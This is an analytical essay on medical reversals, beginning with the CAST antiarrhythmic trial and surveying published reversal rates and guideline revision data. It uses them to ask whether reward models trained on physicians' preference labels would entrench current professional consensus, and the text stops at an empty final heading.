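# Medical reversals and whether reward models trained on expert labels freeze current professional consensus

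## Medical reversals, expert labels and reward models

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), sponsored by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, began enrolling patients in June 1987 to test three heart drugs. Doctors were already giving two of them, encainide and flecainide, to heart attack survivors because they expected the drugs to prevent sudden death. Patients who took these two drugs in the trial died at about two and a half times the rate of patients who took a placebo. This was a medical reversal, meaning that a randomized trial found an established practice to be no better than an earlier or lesser standard of care. Reversals matter for language models that answer medical questions because developers train these models partly on the judgments of physicians, who judge mostly by what their profession believes at the time, and some of those beliefs will turn out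 to be wrong.

### Why the treatment seemed sound

After a heart attack, the damaged heart often produces extra beats that start too early and in the wrong place, the ventricles. Many patients never feel these beats, but *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* cites studies that linked them to a fourfold higher death rate. Doctors in Europe and the United States had worried about sudden death after a heart attack since the 1970s, according to the *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*, and the extra beats were a warning sign that a drug could remove.

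Flecainide came to market in 1986 and encainide in 1987. Both suppressed the extra beats very well, and patients tolerated them better than the older drugs. The manufacturers promoted them hard, and by April 1989 they estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other. The cardiologist James Maloney repeats this figure in an editorial, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1989). The official labeling covered patients with life-threatening rhythms and those with some milder rhythms that caused symptoms, but not people who felt fine.

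The argument for treating those people was that extra beats predict death and the drugs stop extra beats, so the drugs should prevent deaths. Good evidence supported both premises, but none supported the conclusion. Earlier trials of antiarrhythmic drugs had not shown fewer deaths, as DeMets and Friedman point out, and doctors prescribed more of the new ones anyway. They were relying on a surrogate outcome, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about.

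Published work had already given reasons for doubt. In *How the university cardiologist treats ventricular premature beats* (1985), a survey that 65 university cardiologists answered, 98% had seen an antiarrhythmic drug make a patient's rhythm worse. *Management of ventricular arrhythmias occurring in patients after myocardial infarction* (1988), a review published the year before the results came out, argued that treating people merely because they had extra beats had not reduced sudden death and had needlessly exposed many of them to toxic drugs. But it still favored treating complex extra beats in symptom-free patients whose left ventricle was pumping badly.

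### What the trial found

A randomized trial assigns patients to the treatment or the alternative by chance, so any large difference in outcomes between the two groups is probably due to the treatment. CAST enrolled patients with at least six extra heartbeats an hour, few or no symptoms, and a somewhat weakened heart. According to the sponsor's description, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, every patient first took the drugs openly, and only those whose extra beats fell by 80% or more were randomized. Of 2,309 recruits, 1,727 qualified. So by the measure cardiologists were using, the drugs had already worked in every patient who was randomized.

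The statistical plan shows how little anyone expected harm. The investigators designed a one-tailed test, which formally tests for benefit but not for harm. They reasoned that the trial's purpose was not to prove harm, and that no safety board would let a trial run long enough to prove it. The trial's safety board asked for a stricter threshold for benefit and added an advisory boundary for harm, which its members did not think they would need. In September 1988 they saw early figures with the groups labeled only Drug X and Drug Y. There had been 3 sudden deaths in one group and 19 in the other. The members judged the numbers too small to act on and chose not to learn which group was which.

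The encainide and flecainide part of the trial ended in April 1989, after more patients died on the drugs than on placebo. *Preliminary report* (1989) gives 56 deaths among 730 patients on the two drugs (7.7%) and 22 among 725 on placebo (3.0%) over an average of ten months, or roughly one extra death for every 22 people treated. The final tally, including late reports, was 63 deaths or cardiac arrests on the drugs and 26 on placebo; eight of those 89 patients were resuscitated and survived. The third drug, moricizine, had looked slightly favorable at first, but the board ended that part too in 1991. The final count for the first two weeks of treatment was 17 sudden deaths on moricizine and 3 on placebo.

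### Two answers in 1987

Suppose it is 1987 and a company wants its language model to give good advice about heart disease. It asks cardiologists to compare pairs of answers and uses their choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. One question is about a 58-year-old man who had a heart attack two months ago. He feels well, a day-long recording of his heartbeat shows ten extra beats an hour, and his heart is pumping a little weakly. Answer A recommends suppressing the extra beats with encainide or flecainide and repeating the recording to check that the drug worked. Answer B recommends leaving them alone, because no trial has shown that suppressing them saves lives and these drugs sometimes make the rhythm worse.

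Answer A would probably have scored higher. DeMets and Friedman describe a consensus before CAST that suppressing such beats helped patients. The margin is harder to guess because practice was less uniform than belief. In a questionnaire completed before the results were known, only about half of the US cardiologists who responded said they used antiarrhythmic drugs to treat patients like those in the trial. The 1988 review would have supported Answer B for this man, whose heart is only mildly weak, but would have favored treatment for a patient with complex extra beats and a much weaker heart.

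Everything in Answer B was true and available in 1987, so a cardiologist who rated it poorly marked down the better reading of the evidence. An answer claiming that the drugs would more than double the death rate would have been right, but a careful labeler would have had good grounds for rejecting it because nobody could have known that then.

### What counts as a reversal

The definition comes from *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019), which follows earlier work by Vinay Prasad and others. In this definition, the standard of care is whatever a profession expects of its competent members at a given time. In *A decade of reversal* (2013), Prasad's group distinguished reversal from three other types of trial result. A reaffirmation confirms an established practice against a lesser alternative. In a replacement,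 a new practice beats the standard of care, though the old one may have done some good. When a new practice is no better than the current one, the group calls the result "back to the drawing board".

CAST found harm, which makes it an extreme case of a treatment being "no better" than the alternative. Many reversals are findings of no benefit. Herrera-Perez and colleagues describe, for example, a trial of chemotherapy for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. Patients who received the drugs through the liver's artery lived a median of 14.7 months, and those who received them through a vein lived 14.8. Thigh-length compression stockings after a stroke did not prevent clots (10% of patients had one with stockings and 10.5% without), and 5% of wearers had adverse effects, compared with 1% of the others.

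Some cases are weaker still. A trial of yearly mammograms for women in their forties recorded 17% fewer breast cancer deaths in the screened group, with a margin of error from 34% fewer to 4% more. Herrera-Perez and colleagues list it as a reversal because the difference was not statistically significant, but that result doesn't rule out a benefit. They also count a treatment as reversed if it fails to outperform a cheaper established one. So an overturned answer, one that experts endorsed and later trials contradicted, may have led to patients' deaths or only to some expense and inconvenience. Anyone adding up a model's errors has to count these separately.

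A reversal also holds only for the patients in the trial. The CAST investigators wrote that they did not know whether their results applied to anyone else, and regulators kept the drugs approved for life-threatening rhythms. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a later review, accepts the warning against flecainide for people with a past heart attack and a weakened heart, but objects that doctors extended the finding to other heart conditions without direct evidence. A model that learned "flecainide is dangerous" from CAST would have replaced the old mistake with a new one.

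A trial also doesn't measure how many people a drug kills outside it. The writer Thomas Moore alleged in his book *Deadly Medicine* that the new drugs had killed on the scale of a war. In *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997) compared drug sales with national death rates from coronary disease. They found that the death rates fell steadily from 1982 to 1991, even when sales peaked, and concluded that the data excluded 6,000 to 25,000 extra deaths a year. National death rates are a coarse measure, so a smaller number of extra deaths could have gone undetected.

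### Evidence grades

Guideline writers use evidence grades to show how much support a recommendation has. The most widely used system, GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and observational evidence usually starts at low. Reviewers lower the rating for problems such as bias, imprecise results, studies that disagree, or studies that measured something other than what matters to the patient. They can raise it for reasons such as a very large effect.

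American cardiology guidelines use letters to grade the evidence behind each recommendation. Level A means several randomized trials or a pooled analysis of them, level B means a single randomized trial or nonrandomized studies, and level C means expert opinion or very limited data. Newer editions subdivide B and C. A separate scale records how strongly the panel recommends the action, so a panel can strongly recommend something on level C evidence.

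By these standards, the belief that suppression saved lives would have rated poorly in 1987. GRADE would have lowered its rating because the supporting trials had counted abnormal heartbeats rather than deaths, and the letter system would have put it at or near C. A cardiologist's choice of Answer A over Answer B doesn't record the quality of the evidence behind it, so the data look the same whether the cardiologist had ten trials in mind or none.

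### From expert labels to a trained model

An expert label is a credentialed professional's judgment of a model's answer. It can be a choice between two answers, a score, or a written criterion. To collect choices, the developer has a language model write two answers to the same question and a physician pick the better one, and repeats this many thousands of times. The reward model is usually a language model modified to output a single number. Training raises that number slightly for the answer the physician chose and lowers it slightly for the one rejected. Where physicians disagree, these changes partly cancel, and the gap between the two answers' numbers ends up smaller.

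After training on enough pairs, the reward model can score answers that no physician has read, which is why developers build one. It also applies the physicians' habits of judgment to new cases. Labels from 1987 might well have trained it to give higher scores to answers that correct abnormal readings, and it would have done so even for conditions the cardiologists never considered.

Physicians take no part in the next stage. The language model writes answers to many questions, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the reference model, which is the language model as it was before this stage. The weaker the penalty, the more a small difference in score can change the trained model's answers.

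Some developers instead have physicians write a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each, and have another model check each answer against it. A cardiologist in 1987 could have allotted five points for "recommends drug treatment to suppress ventricular ectopy" (the extra beats). Answer B would then have lost those five points, however strong its argument.

Patient outcomes affect a reward model trained on expert labels only if a labeler already knows about them. The approach may still work, because language models also learn from the medical literature, including trials, and physicians may reward answers that are frank about weak evidence. If enough of them did, a reward model would learn that preference too.

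### Three claims to keep apart

The worry that such training freezes current medical opinion combines three claims, and each could fail on its own.

One concern is that the answers experts endorse are often wrong. *A decade of reversal* counts 146 reversals among 363 published tests of established medical practice. Researchers do not choose which practices to test at random, so the rate among all the practices doctors recommend could be quite different.

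Training may also turn a majority view into near-certainty. If 70 of 100 cardiologists preferred Answer A, which recommends the drugs, a model might still give Answer B some of the time or mention the disagreement, or it might recommend the drugs to almost everyone who asked. Only in the last case would training have added to the profession's existing error.

The remaining claim is that the error persists after evidence contradicts it. Herrera-Perez and colleagues say that doctors abandon reversed practices slowly and with resistance, but CAST was an exception. Within days the sponsor had told the press, and the regulator and the manufacturers were asking physicians to contact their patients. According to Anderson and colleagues' figures, sales of the drug class that included encainide and flecainide fell by 75%. Those warnings would not have changed labels already stored in a data set. A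 cardiologist's 1987 label would still have favored Answer A in 1990 unless someone had known which labels to look for and gone back to find it.

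## Estimating how often an endorsed practice is wrong

Vinay Prasad and his colleagues have twice searched leading medical journals for studies that tested practices doctors already used. In one search 40% of the tests ended in a reversal, and in the other 24% did. Neither figure is the chance that a given piece of standard medical advice is wrong. In a commentary quoted by KevinMD (2012), Prasad, Adam Cifu and John Ioannidis wrote: "How many established standards of medical care are wrong? It is not known." Combining the counts with plausible assumptions gives an estimate that between about 4% and 21% of endorsed practices are wrong, with most of that range due to a number nobody has measured.

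### Two searches of the journals

For *A decade of reversal*, Prasad's group read all 2,044 original articles that the New England Journal of Medicine published from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 1,344 concerned a medical practice, such as a drug, an operation, a screening test or a change in how hospitals organize care. Of those, 981 tested something new and 363 tested standard care. Among the 363, 146 contradicted standard care and 138 reaffirmed it. The other 79 were inconclusive, according to the publisher's press release, Medical Xpress' *Researchers identify 146 contemporary medical practices offering no net benefits* (2013).

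Herrera-Perez and colleagues, a team that again included Prasad, widened the search to JAMA and the Lancet for 2003 to 2017. They added the New England Journal for 2011 to 2017, starting where the earlier count had stopped. This time they admitted only randomized trials. From 7,036 original articles they kept 3,017 trials of a medical practice and sorted them as follows:

- 1,373 tested novel practices, meaning ones that doctors used only inside clinical trials.
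- 1,229 tested established practices and came out positive or inconclusive.
- 415 tested established practices and came out negative. The team called these tentative reversals.

For each of the 415 tentative reversals, the team looked for a systematic review, a study that gathers the trials on a question and often pools their results. Reviews contradicted 19 of the reversals, which the team removed, leaving 396.

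Two people judged each article independently, a third settled disagreements, and four physicians checked the final list. They called a trial negative if the practice missed the main goal the investigators had set. They also called it negative if it measured an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death or quality of life, and the practice showed no statistically significant advantage over the lesser alternative. Mixed results, such as stroke patients living longer but functioning no better, counted as inconclusive.

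The figure of 396 counts trials, so the number of distinct practices is smaller. Among the 20 trials the paper lists as examples, coronary bypass surgery on a beating heart appears twice, for a trial from 2016 and another from 2017. A practice that researchers test repeatedly therefore counts for more in these figures than one they test once.

### What to divide by

The same reversals give very different rates depending on what they are a share of.

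| Reversals as a share of | *A decade of reversal* | Herrera-Perez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| All original articles | 146 of 2,044 (7%) | 396 of 7,036 (6%) |
| All tests of a medical practice | 146 of 1,344 (11%) | 396 of 3,017 (13%) |
| Tests of established practice | 146 of 363 (40%) | 396 of 1,644 (24%) |
| Tests of established practice that reached a verdict | 146 of 284 (51%) | not reported |

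The two searches nearly agree in the first two rows but differ on established practice, because the 2013 team classed 27% of its articles as tests of established practice and the 2019 team classed 54% of its trials that way. Some of that gap may reflect real differences between journals and periods. But the 2019 team also used a broad definition, counting a practice as established if a guideline recommended it or if the team could show that doctors used it outside a trial, even intermittently. This definition includes more trials of partly adopted practices, which lowers the reversal rate if those trials succeed more often than the rest.

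The 13% figure is the least useful for judging physicians' labels because its denominator includes practices that no labeler would yet have endorsed. The 24% and 40% figures are more useful because they estimate how often an established practice fails when researchers have tested it and a leading journal has published the result.

Prasad has sometimes read the figures more broadly. In the press release he said that 40% of current medical practice "was found to offer no benefits" in the survey, though he added that the reversals were not definitive for any of the practices. In *The reversal of cardiology practices*, Prasad and Cifu (2013) wrote that nearly half of medical practices may be in error. They put the share at 46%, although 146 of 363 is 40%. The neurologist Steven Novella objected on the blog Science-Based Medicine that the count doesn't support this conclusion, because researchers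 are more likely to study controversial treatments than settled ones.

### Following claims forward

Another way to measure error is to check a set of published claims against later research. *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research* (Ioannidis, 2005) examined 49 treatment studies that were published between 1990 and 2003 and had each been cited more than 1,000 times. Of these, 45 claimed that the treatment worked. Ioannidis then looked for later research that was about as large or larger, or better controlled.

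Later studies had contradicted 7 of the 45 claims (16%), found a much weaker effect for another 7 (typically half the original benefit or less), and replicated 20 (44%). The remaining 11 (24%) had gone largely unchallenged. Excluding those 11 raises the contradicted share from 16% to 21%.

The claims that failed mostly came from weakly designed studies. Later research outright contradicted four of the six claims from nonrandomized studies, but only three of the 39 from randomized trials. The trials whose results failed or shrank were also smaller, with a median of 624 patients against 2,165 for the others. One trial of 200 patients suggested that an antibody almost halved deaths from a severe bacterial infection of the blood, but a trial more than ten times as large found no benefit.

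Ioannidis studied famous papers rather than what doctors recommend, so some of the claims may never have become standard care. He noted that no practice guideline still recommended any of the contradicted treatments. He also cautioned that a later study that contradicts an earlier one isn't necessarily correct, since the two may have enrolled different kinds of patients.

In *Evidence reversals in primary care research*, Ruchon, Grad and colleagues followed less prominent results for longer. They started with 408 randomized trials published from 2002 to 2005. An alert service for family doctors had selected these trials because they were well conducted and measured outcomes patients care about. In 2019, Ruchon and colleagues compared each result with the current entry in DynaMed, a reference work for clinicians. The evidence had reversed for 35 trials (9%). In 18 of those (4% of the whole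 set), a treatment that had looked better turned out not to be.

That is far below 24% or 40%. Ruchon and colleagues say the gap arises because their trials had passed a quality screen, whereas Prasad had studied practices that doctors adopted without good evidence. Their figure is probably a little low because they counted results that nobody had revisited as "not reversed", along with results that later research had confirmed.

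### How practices come to trial

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 endorsed practices are wrong, and that researchers are fairly good at guessing which ones. They test 40 of the wrong practices and 60 of the sound ones. The trials then reverse 40% of the practices tested, although only 10% of all the practices were wrong. This is selection bias, and Novella essentially objects that something similar produced the reported 40%.

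Established practices that get tested are likely to be wrong more often than those that don't. Trials are expensive, and ethics committees approve them only when there is real doubt about which treatment is better, so nobody runs a trial of setting broken bones. Journals may add to the effect. Novella reports a suggestion from his colleague David Gorski that a leading journal may prefer high-impact results, which means new treatments that work and old ones that don't. The 2013 count fits that pattern. New practices beat the standard of care in 756 of 981 articles (77%), while established practices held up in only 138 of 363 (38%). Novella also cites a study by Benjamin Djulbegovic of 860 late-stage trials, in which the new treatment won only a little more than half the time, so the New England Journal was apparently publishing an unusually high share of successes for new treatments. It is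 harder to tell whether it also published an unusually high share of failures for old ones, because no one has a comparable figure for established practices across all journals.

Selection can also make reversal counts miss errors, because doctors who are certain about a practice may refuse to let anyone test it. Prasad and Cifu recall that recruitment for CAST, the trial of drugs to suppress extra heartbeats, was slow because many cardiologists thought it unethical to risk giving patients a placebo. Those cardiologists were wrong, but the trial might never have happened if they had been a little more confident.

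Companies also have little to gain from testing products that already sell. Herrera-Perez and colleagues report that industry was the sole funder of 9% of the 396 reversal trials and a partial funder of another 22%. They compare this with an industry share of 35% to 49% among trials in the main US registry. The gap is modest once shared funding is included, but it suggests that many established products would go untested if public bodies did not pay for trials.

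A peer reviewer of the 2019 paper assumed that publication bias makes reversals less likely to come to light. A commenter on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog argued that the bias depends on what has already been published, because a negative result is hard to publish by itself but becomes newsworthy once a famous journal has printed a positive one. Neither offered data. On balance, researchers' preference for testing doubtful practices probably pushes the published reversal rate above the true error rate, though probably not in every field.

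### How firm the reversals are

Apart from selection, a trial can fail to show a benefit by chance even when the practice works. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals (53%) and were inconclusive for another 109 (28%). The team found no review for the remaining 78 (20%).

Some reversals are well established. American and British professional bodies supported immediate delivery for women whose waters broke a few weeks early, mainly for fear of infection in the newborn. In the trial that tested this, serious infection was about as common whether doctors delivered the baby at once (2%) or waited (3%), and the babies delivered at once had more trouble breathing. A later review by Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, confirmed the finding and linked immediate delivery to more newborn deaths.

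Nicotine patches in pregnancy are a much less certain entry, because it is unclear whether they work. In a trial of 1,050 pregnant smokers, 9.4% of those on patches quit, compared with 7.6% of those on a placebo. Given the margin of error, patches could have lowered the odds of quitting by about a fifth or nearly doubled them. A later Cochrane review found that nicotine replacement raised quitting by roughly 40%, but the benefit seemed to disappear when the review excluded trials without a placebo.

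Coders who go by statistical significance will count as negative some trials that pointed toward a benefit, as with the trial of mammograms for women in their forties. Gelman raised this concern in *How to think about medical reversals* (2019), on his blog, Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science. Investigators commonly plan a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit they hope for. If every established practice delivered that benefit, one trial in five would still miss it, and counting this way could produce a "reversal rate" of 20%, compared with the observed rate of 24%.

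The systematic reviews are the best evidence against such a generous reading. If most of the tentative reversals came from trials that missed a real benefit by chance, pooling more trials should have shown that many of the practices work. Where reviews reached a verdict, they confirmed 209 reversals and contradicted only 19. This check is weaker than it looks because the team accepted a review as confirmation only if it included the original trial, so the two were not independent. A cautious reader could count only the 209 confirmed reversals, or 13% of trials of established practice. A reader on Gelman's blog defended the counts on practical grounds, arguing that an expensive, invasive treatment that can't beat a cheap, simple one even by this low standard probably isn't worth having.

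eLife published its reviewers' letter with the authors' replies, and the exchange covers most of the other objections to *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*. The reviewers asked whether the definition of a reversal was too permissive, since some of the practices might never have been widespread or recommended. The authors called this a fair point. They said that use might range from "some use to near total use", and that settling the matter would require searching administrative databases for every practice. They planned to do so later for selected reversals. This objection is the most damaging one for anyone studying expert labels, because a practice that only a few doctors followed is weak evidence of what a panel of physicians would have endorsed.

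The reviewers also asked whether the authors had given more weight to better-designed trials. They had not. They said they left questions of quality to the systematic reviews and preferred those by Cochrane, which supplied 147 of the 209 confirmations. That is reasonable for the practices with a good review, but it doesn't address the 78 without one. When the reviewers asked how large the reversals were, and whether they were decisive or marginal, the authors replied that the work was descriptive and added information on funding but not on size.

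If another of the reviewers' complaints is right, the count is too low. They argued that an inconclusive result should leave the burden of proof on a treatment's advocates, instead of letting the treatment pass as harmless. The authors kept their rule, so an unknown number of the 1,229 trials they set aside found no clear benefit from the practice they tested. The reviewers also regretted that the authors had left out the BMJ, which has a record of publishing this kind of work. The authors answered that they had agreed on three journals with their funder, and that reading those had already taken 7,000 hours.

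### A worked estimate

The pieces fit into a short formula. Let *t* be the share of endorsed practices that researchers will eventually test properly, *f* the share of those that fail, and *u* the share of the untested ones that are wrong. Then

overall error rate = *t* × *f* + (1 − *t*) × *u*

Suppose researchers test 10% of 1,000 endorsed practices, 30% of the tested practices fail, and 5% of the untested ones are wrong. Then 30 of the 100 tested practices and 45 of the 900 untested ones are wrong, which makes 75 in 1,000, or 7.5%.

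The 30% lies between the two published reversal rates. The 10% is a guess. The nearest published figure, which Prasad and Cifu cite, is the 11% of American cardiology guideline recommendations that rest on level A evidence, but that figure describes trials already done in an unusually well-studied field. The 5% is also a guess, and the table shows why it is the most concerning of the three assumptions. Each row changes one assumption and holds the other two fixed.

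| Assumption | Starting value | Low value and result | High value and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of practices tested | 10% | 5% gives 6.3% | 20% gives 10% |
| Share of tested practices that fail | 30% | 13% gives 5.8% | 51% gives 9.6% |
| Share of untested practices that are wrong | 5% | 1% gives 3.9% | 20% gives 21% |

The failure rate among tested practices, which published counts measure and their critics dispute, has little effect on the overall error rate. Raising it from 24% to 40% raises the overall rate only from 6.9% to 8.5%. The error rate among untested practices matters far more because they make up nine-tenths of the total. Each percentage point added to that rate raises the overall rate by 0.9 points, compared with 0.1 for tested practices.

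The same estimate can be made from how well researchers choose what to test. In the starting case they test 30 of the 75 wrong practices (40%) but only 70 of the 925 sound ones (just under 8%), so a wrong practice is *k* times as likely to reach a trial as a sound one, where *k* is about five. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an endorsed practice is wrong equal the odds among tested practices divided by *k*, so the calculation doesn't need the share of practices tested. With a 30% failure rate, the odds among tested practices are 30 to 70. If researchers chose at random, *k* would be 1 and 30% of all endorsed practices would be wrong. If wrong practices were twice as likely to reach a trial, the figure would be 18%, and if they were ten times as likely, it would be 4%.

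Any estimate of how often medicine is wrong therefore depends largely on *k*. Measuring *k* would require randomized trials of a random sample of endorsed practices, and ethics committees would not allow many of those trials. The follow-up by Ruchon and colleagues gives a rough comparison. About 4% of their results went from favorable to unfavorable within 17 years, although each of those had initially been supported by a sound trial. Practices that have never had such a trial should do worse on average, so 5% looks optimistic. But some practices have never had a trial because their benefit is obvious, and these lower the average error rate. An overall rate of around 10% seems as defensible as 7.5%. A rate of 40% could be right only if researchers were no better than chance at spotting doubtful practices and the higher of the two counts were correct.

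Correcting labels as new trials appear would catch at most 40% of the errors in the starting case, because trials expose only 30 of the 75 wrong practices. The other 45 stay in the data with nothing to mark them as wrong, though some may be easier to suspect than to prove wrong, for example because a guideline gives them a low evidence grade.

### From practices to answers

The error rate for a language model's answers can differ from the error rate for practices. One reason is that an answer often contains several recommendations. If each has a 7.5% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, an answer with five recommendations has a 32% chance of containing at least one mistake. The true figure would be lower because real errors tend to cluster, since one bad theory can support several bad recommendations. Another reason is that people ask about some conditions far more often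 than others, so one mistake about a common condition can affect more answers than dozens of mistakes about rare ones. None of the counts weights practices by how often doctors use them.

The reversal counts also include only treatments that doctors used and should not have. Experts can wrongly dismiss treatments too. Of the 35 reversals that Ruchon and colleagues found, 17 went from negative to positive. In 2003, a trial of 184 children with sore throats found that a steroid, dexamethasone, made no important difference to how soon the pain eased. Six years later, a pooled analysis of eight trials found that steroids brought relief about six hours sooner. A physician labeling answers in 2004 could have cited a good trial to justify marking down the answer that later evidence favored. If experts wrongly dismiss treatments about as often as they wrongly endorse them, the reversal counts miss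 about half of the errors.

Advice can also become outdated without having been wrong when it was given. Doctors recommended aspirin for decades to prevent first heart attacks. Ruchon and colleagues attribute the change in the evidence to a change in the population: fewer people smoke and the underlying risk of heart disease has fallen, so the danger of bleeding in the gut now seems to outweigh the benefit. A label that favored aspirin may have been correct when a physician gave it, and checking the physician's reasoning would not have revealed that the advice would later change.

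## Finding the recommendations most likely to be overturned

If roughly one endorsed practice in ten is wrong, anyone collecting physicians' labels would want to know which ones before paying for labels. Evidence grades help a little. When American cardiology panels revised their guidelines, they weakened or dropped 26% of their strongest recommendations that rested on opinion, and about 10% of those that rested on several randomized trials. Checking for published evidence against an answer also helps, because experts have sometimes taken more than ten years to accept the results of published trials.

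### What guideline panels kept

Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) compared successive editions of 11 guidelines from the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association. The earlier editions came out between 1998 and 2007 and the revisions between 2006 and 2013. The topics ranged from heart failure and bypass surgery to preventing heart disease in women (Healio, *Durability of cardiology guideline recommendations varied over time*, 2014). Four reviewers looked in the next edition for the counterpart of every Class I recommendation, meaning one that doctors should use a treatment or procedure. Of the 619 recommendations, the guideline panels kept 495 (80%), downgraded or reversed 57 (9.2%) and omitted 67 (10.8%).

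None of these figures measures how often recommendations are wrong. A downgrade may only change "should" to "is reasonable". A panel may omit a recommendation because it was wrong or because it had become too obvious to include. A recommendation can also survive because nobody has tested it.

The evidence level was available for 448 of the 619, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Study Assesses Strength of Clinical Practice Guidelines Over Time*. For those, the results were:

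| Support for the recommendation | Kept | Downgraded, reversed or omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Several randomized trials | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| One randomized trial, or observational data | 81.0% | 19.0% |
| Expert opinion | 73.7% | 26.3% |

In the top row, panels omitted 5.7% and downgraded or reversed 3.8%, as the physicians' digest NEJM Journal Watch notes.

Some of the difference between rows comes from differences between guidelines. One panel kept 94.1% of its Class I recommendations and another kept 15.4%, though the margin of error on the lower figure runs from 1.9% to 45.4%, so that panel's list must have been very short. Neuman and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis that adjusted for these differences. Compared with recommendations that rested on several trials, the odds of a downgrade, reversal or omission were 3.1 times as high for those based on opinion and 3.5 times as high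 for those based on a single trial or observational data. In the raw percentages, those ratios are about 3.4 and 2.2. After the adjustment, a single trial seems to protect a recommendation no better than opinion does, so the dependable distinction is between recommendations backed by several trials and all the others.

The study's design could not establish why recommendations were downgraded. Penn Today, the news site of the university where Neuman worked, reports that extra analyses suggested new research was not usually the cause. Experts may have downgraded many of the recommendations because they came to interpret the existing studies differently. If so, the earlier panel could have reached the better interpretation from the studies it had, and so could a careful labeler.

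### Outright reversals in gastroenterology

A stricter definition gives a much smaller count. Gholami, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines*, searched 1,022 guidelines that 20 societies had published from 1990 to 2019. They found 129 topics with at least two editions to compare. To count as a reversal, a change had to meet two conditions:

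- The newer edition recommends against a practice that an earlier edition from the same society had recommended.
- The newer edition does not put another test or treatment in its place.

Only 11 changes qualified, in 10 of the guidelines. That is 8% of the topics, but a guideline contains many recommendations, so the rate per recommendation must be far lower. The second condition also excludes the most common reason advice changes, which is that something better becomes available.

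A few of the 11 fit the definition loosely. An American liver society had listed morbid obesity as a reason to refuse a transplant and later made it only a relative contraindication, which relaxed a prohibition rather than withdrawing a treatment. A Japanese society had told doctors to switch some patients from warfarin to heparin before risky procedures and later suggested continuing the warfarin or using a newer drug, which looks like a replacement.

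Four of the 11 recommendations had originally cited at least one randomized trial. Three rested on observational studies, one on another society's guideline and one on two animal experiments. The other two cited nothing that directly supported them. Gholami and colleagues did not count how many weak and strong recommendations survived, and they say their data cannot show whether weak ones fail more often.

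The four recommendations that were based on trials show the risk of trusting a grade without looking at the trials. In 2000 the British Society of Gastroenterology recommended the drug isosorbide mononitrate to prevent a first bleed from swollen veins in the gullet, for patients who could have neither of the usual treatments. The panel rated the evidence as strong, but the trials it cited had compared the drug with a beta-blocker and found no significant difference, which is poor evidence that two drugs work equally well. A later trial compared isosorbide mononitrate with a placebo and found that it reduced neither bleeding nor deaths.

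The European liver association's advice on pentoxifylline, a drug for severe alcoholic hepatitis, shows how experts can read the same trial differently. In 2012 the association recommended the drug for some patients, citing three trials that suggested it protected the kidneys. In 2018 it withdrew the advice, citing four trials in which the drug did not improve survival. One trial, cited both times, had found less kidney failure but no gain in survival. The 2012 panel used the kidney result, and the 2018 panel used the survival result.

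Gholami and colleagues contrast the small number of reversals they found with the 40% reversal rate among published tests of established practice. They suggest that most weak recommendations are never tested in a good trial, and that specialist societies are slow to accept evidence against their own practices. If they are right, the fact that a guideline has never changed gives a person buying labels little assurance that it is correct.

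### How much current advice is exposed

Most cardiology recommendations lack the strongest kind of evidence, even though cardiology is unusually well studied. In *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology*, Gomes, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) tallied the evidence levels that panels had assigned to their recommendations in 76 European and American guidelines from 2013 to 2024. Of nearly 11,000 recommendations, 14.1% had level A evidence, which here means several randomized trials or one large one. Another 46.0% rested on expert opinion, and the remaining 40% had evidence between those levels. The level A share was between 3% and 9% in guidelines on valve disease, general cardiology and heart rhythm, the area that included the CAST drugs.

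These totals include guidelines that newer editions have since replaced, but leaving those out would probably change little. The level A share stayed roughly flat throughout the period and was 16.2% in the 2024 guidelines.

Together, the two cardiology studies give a rough idea of how well the evidence level works as a filter. The estimate assumes 100 recommendations with the mix that Gomes and colleagues found, and that panels revise them at the rates in the table above.

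- 14 rest on level A evidence, and panels weaken or drop 1.3 of them.
- 40 rest on a single trial or observational data, and panels weaken or drop 7.6.
- 46 rest on opinion, and panels weaken or drop 12.1.

About 21 would change. A developer who sent every opinion-based answer for extra review would review 46% of the answers and catch 58% of the changes, which is little better than the 46% that a random selection of the same size would catch. The grade is more useful for identifying answers that can probably be left alone, since level A recommendations make up 14% of the total but only 6% of the changes. The calculation applies rates from Class I recommendations in American guidelines to all classes in both American and European guidelines, so the exact figures aren't very reliable. It also counts only changes in guidelines, and a wrong opinion can go unchanged for decades if nobody tests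 it.

Opinion is a poor filter partly because it covers two very different kinds of advice. Gomes and colleagues give the example of checking a patient with a dangerous heart rhythm for a reversible cause, which is unlikely to be tested in a trial and doesn't need to be. The belief that suppressing extra heartbeats saved lives also rested on opinion, but it depended on a surrogate outcome and on drugs with known dangers. A reviewer can usually tell the two kinds apart by asking whether the benefit is visible in the patient or inferred from a measurement.

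The grade can also understate the evidence. Gomes and colleagues cite a stroke-risk score that a 2024 European guideline supported with opinion alone, although they think an analysis of national patient data could have justified a higher level. They also found that 45 of the 47 European guidelines declared no systematic literature search, while 27 of the 29 American ones described one. A European recommendation may therefore be graded "expert opinion" either because no trial exists or because the panel did not search thoroughly enough to find one.

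### Years of delay

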